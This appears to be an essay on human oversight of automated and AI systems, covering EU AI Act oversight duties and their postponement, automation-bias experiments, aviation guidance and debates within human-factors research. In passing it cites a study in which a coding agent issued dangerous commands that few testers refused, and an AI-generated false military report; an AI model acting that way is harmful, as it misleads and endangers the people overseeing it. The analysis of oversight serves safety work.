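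Engineers still find meaningful human control hard to use as a concept. Calvert writes that different fields have interpreted it differently, although researchers have devised a score for how much meaningful control each person involved with an automated car can exert over it. Liu and Xu note that the term has no universally accepted definition and isn't part of international humanitarian law. Tracing is even harder for trained components, which even their developers may not fully understand.

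### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee *high-risk* AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. The ISO/IEC specification on controllability, by contrast, accepts a machine as the controller.

Article 14 requires *providers*, the organisations that develop or supply a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Providers must build in the means of oversight where possible, and identify any measures that *deployers*, the organisations using the system, should put in place. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. For some systems that identify people remotely from faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before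 anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the original start date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the law delays the part of the Act that contains them. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

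Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do. Many of these demands correspond to things researchers have already tested.

| The overseer must be able to | What people have managed |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits | Students predicted an AI's moon landings less well than a human's, and did not notice the difference |
| Monitor it and detect anomalies | Only 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command from a coding agent |
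| Stay aware of automation bias | Students followed wrong advice about 65% of the time, though they knew the gauges beside it were always right |
| Interpret its output correctly | A fuller display helped students accept good advice but not reject bad advice |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Developers rejected 39% of a coding agent's plans, but the Lion Air pilots could not keep MCAS from pushing the nose down |
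| Stop it safely | This works when the system has a safe state and the operator has time to reach it |

People come closest to meeting the last two demands, as long as they have enough time and already know that something is wrong. They are worst at noticing that something is wrong, and the other demands depend on it. A training slide can easily satisfy the demand that people be aware of automation bias, but the gauge experiment suggests that knowing better doesn't stop people from following bad advice.

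The Act requires a provider to *enable* people to do these things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, but the provider doesn't have to show that they succeed at any particular rate. Endsley, interviewed for the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, says that tests should establish how a system works with people as well as expose its software faults. A regulator could apply this by asking how many planted errors the overseers caught in those tests.

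Drones come under separate EU aviation law, so Article 14 would not apply directly to the fleet's flight systems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 that distinguishes two kinds of human-AI teaming. In *cooperation*, the AI helps a person with tasks divided between them in advance, and the person keeps full authority. In *collaboration*, the two work towards a shared goal and can reassign tasks as they go, and the person has only partial authority. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on a first regulatory proposal for AI in aviation.

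The guidance calls for systems that support a shared picture of the situation and prompt a cross-check when procedures require a person to validate a decision. Both aims are sensible, but a shared picture is harder to achieve when the division of tasks changes, and anchoring makes the cross-check less effective.

### Oversight in name only

An oversight rule that overestimates what people can do may be worse than having no rule. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the term to mean calling a system safe because it has a "human in the loop" without explaining what that person can see or change. They draw on Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that oversight policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm. An agency can cite the overseer to justify using the algorithm, and can then blame the same person when it goes wrong.

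Patriot fits this description. US policy required "positive human control" over such systems, but Hawley found that developers and users considered the requirement met when there was little more than "a warm body" at the controls. After Patriot shot down the F-18 and killed its pilot, investigators wanted to reprimand an operator in that role.

The law can also encourage token oversight. Wilson and colleagues note that some protections in the EU's data-protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing". An organisation that wants to avoid them therefore has a reason to add a person to the process, even one who never changes a decision.

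These are good arguments against weak rules, but they don't show that oversight is pointless. Green himself proposed that agencies should have to produce evidence that people can oversee an algorithm before using it. Wilson and colleagues also repeat Green's claim that there is no empirical evidence of improvement from human oversight, which is too strong. In a meta-analysis they cite, by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI together outperformed either alone when the people were better judges than the AI. People also stopped the US military from boarding a ship on the basis of a false AI-generated report.

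### Doubts about human factors itself

In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) make the more basic criticism that human-factors researchers since Paul Fitts have mistakenly treated people as unreliable machines whose variable behaviour needs controlling. They argue that the field's usual remedies of training, procedures, design and automation often make the problem worse, because each relies on someone's guess about how the work will go. When that guess is wrong, people have to improvise, and the remedies have left them less room to do so.

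Their best example comes from Richard Cook and David Woods, who studied anaesthetic teams using a new system for monitoring patients during heart operations. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, the teams had to assign the channels, zero the sensors and rearrange the screen before every operation. The teams came to call the result the "normal" screen. The system worked because of adjustments its designers had not planned.

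Hollnagel and Dekker say that designers end up relying on an imaginary worker who follows every procedure but becomes creative as soon as one fails. The Army's rote drills suggest that training people to follow procedures can hinder that creativity. STPA has a similar weakness. An analyst can list only the unsafe commands they think of, and a constraint that blocks one of them may also block the improvisation needed in an unforeseen emergency.

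But Hollnagel and Dekker's essay relies on selected cases and doesn't measure how often improvisation helps. Improvisation can also kill people, as when the Air France copilots' control inputs destabilised a flyable aircraft. They accept that variation has to stay within limits but give little guidance on where those limits should be.

Defenders of the field have mostly answered other critics. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, respond to Joost de Winter and Yke Bauke Eisma, who described the discipline as fading and its concepts, including situation awareness, as invalid. They cite Endsley's own meta-analysis of 243 studies, in which objective measures of situation awareness predicted performance in 89% of the studies that used them. The average correlation was 0.46, so awareness accounted for roughly a fifth of the variation in performance, a useful but limited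 share. Another research group found that awareness and performance were not well correlated. De Winter and Eisma (2025), in *Ergonomics and human factors*, replied that the field is still lagging behind developments in AI.

Endsley and Sasangohar also concede that laboratory studies of undergraduates may miss the problems of real users, and want more research in real workplaces. That brings them closer to Hollnagel and Dekker than the tone of the debate suggests. Others in the field have moved the same way. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* describes a shift away from an "old view" of human error. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a response to an earlier critique by Dekker, argues that systems, not individual people, lose situation awareness. On that view, an investigator of the F-18 incident would ask why the batteries' mode wasn't obvious to whoever gave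 the order, as well as why the tactical director didn't have it in mind.

Hollnagel and Dekker's most practical suggestion is to ask workers why they do things their own way and what is the stupidest thing the company asks them to do. A drone operator might answer that they set a kitchen timer for 55 minutes whenever they close an area, because closures expire without warning. The company would then learn about the hazard, and that it had been relying on the operator to prevent it, before someone forgot to set the timer.
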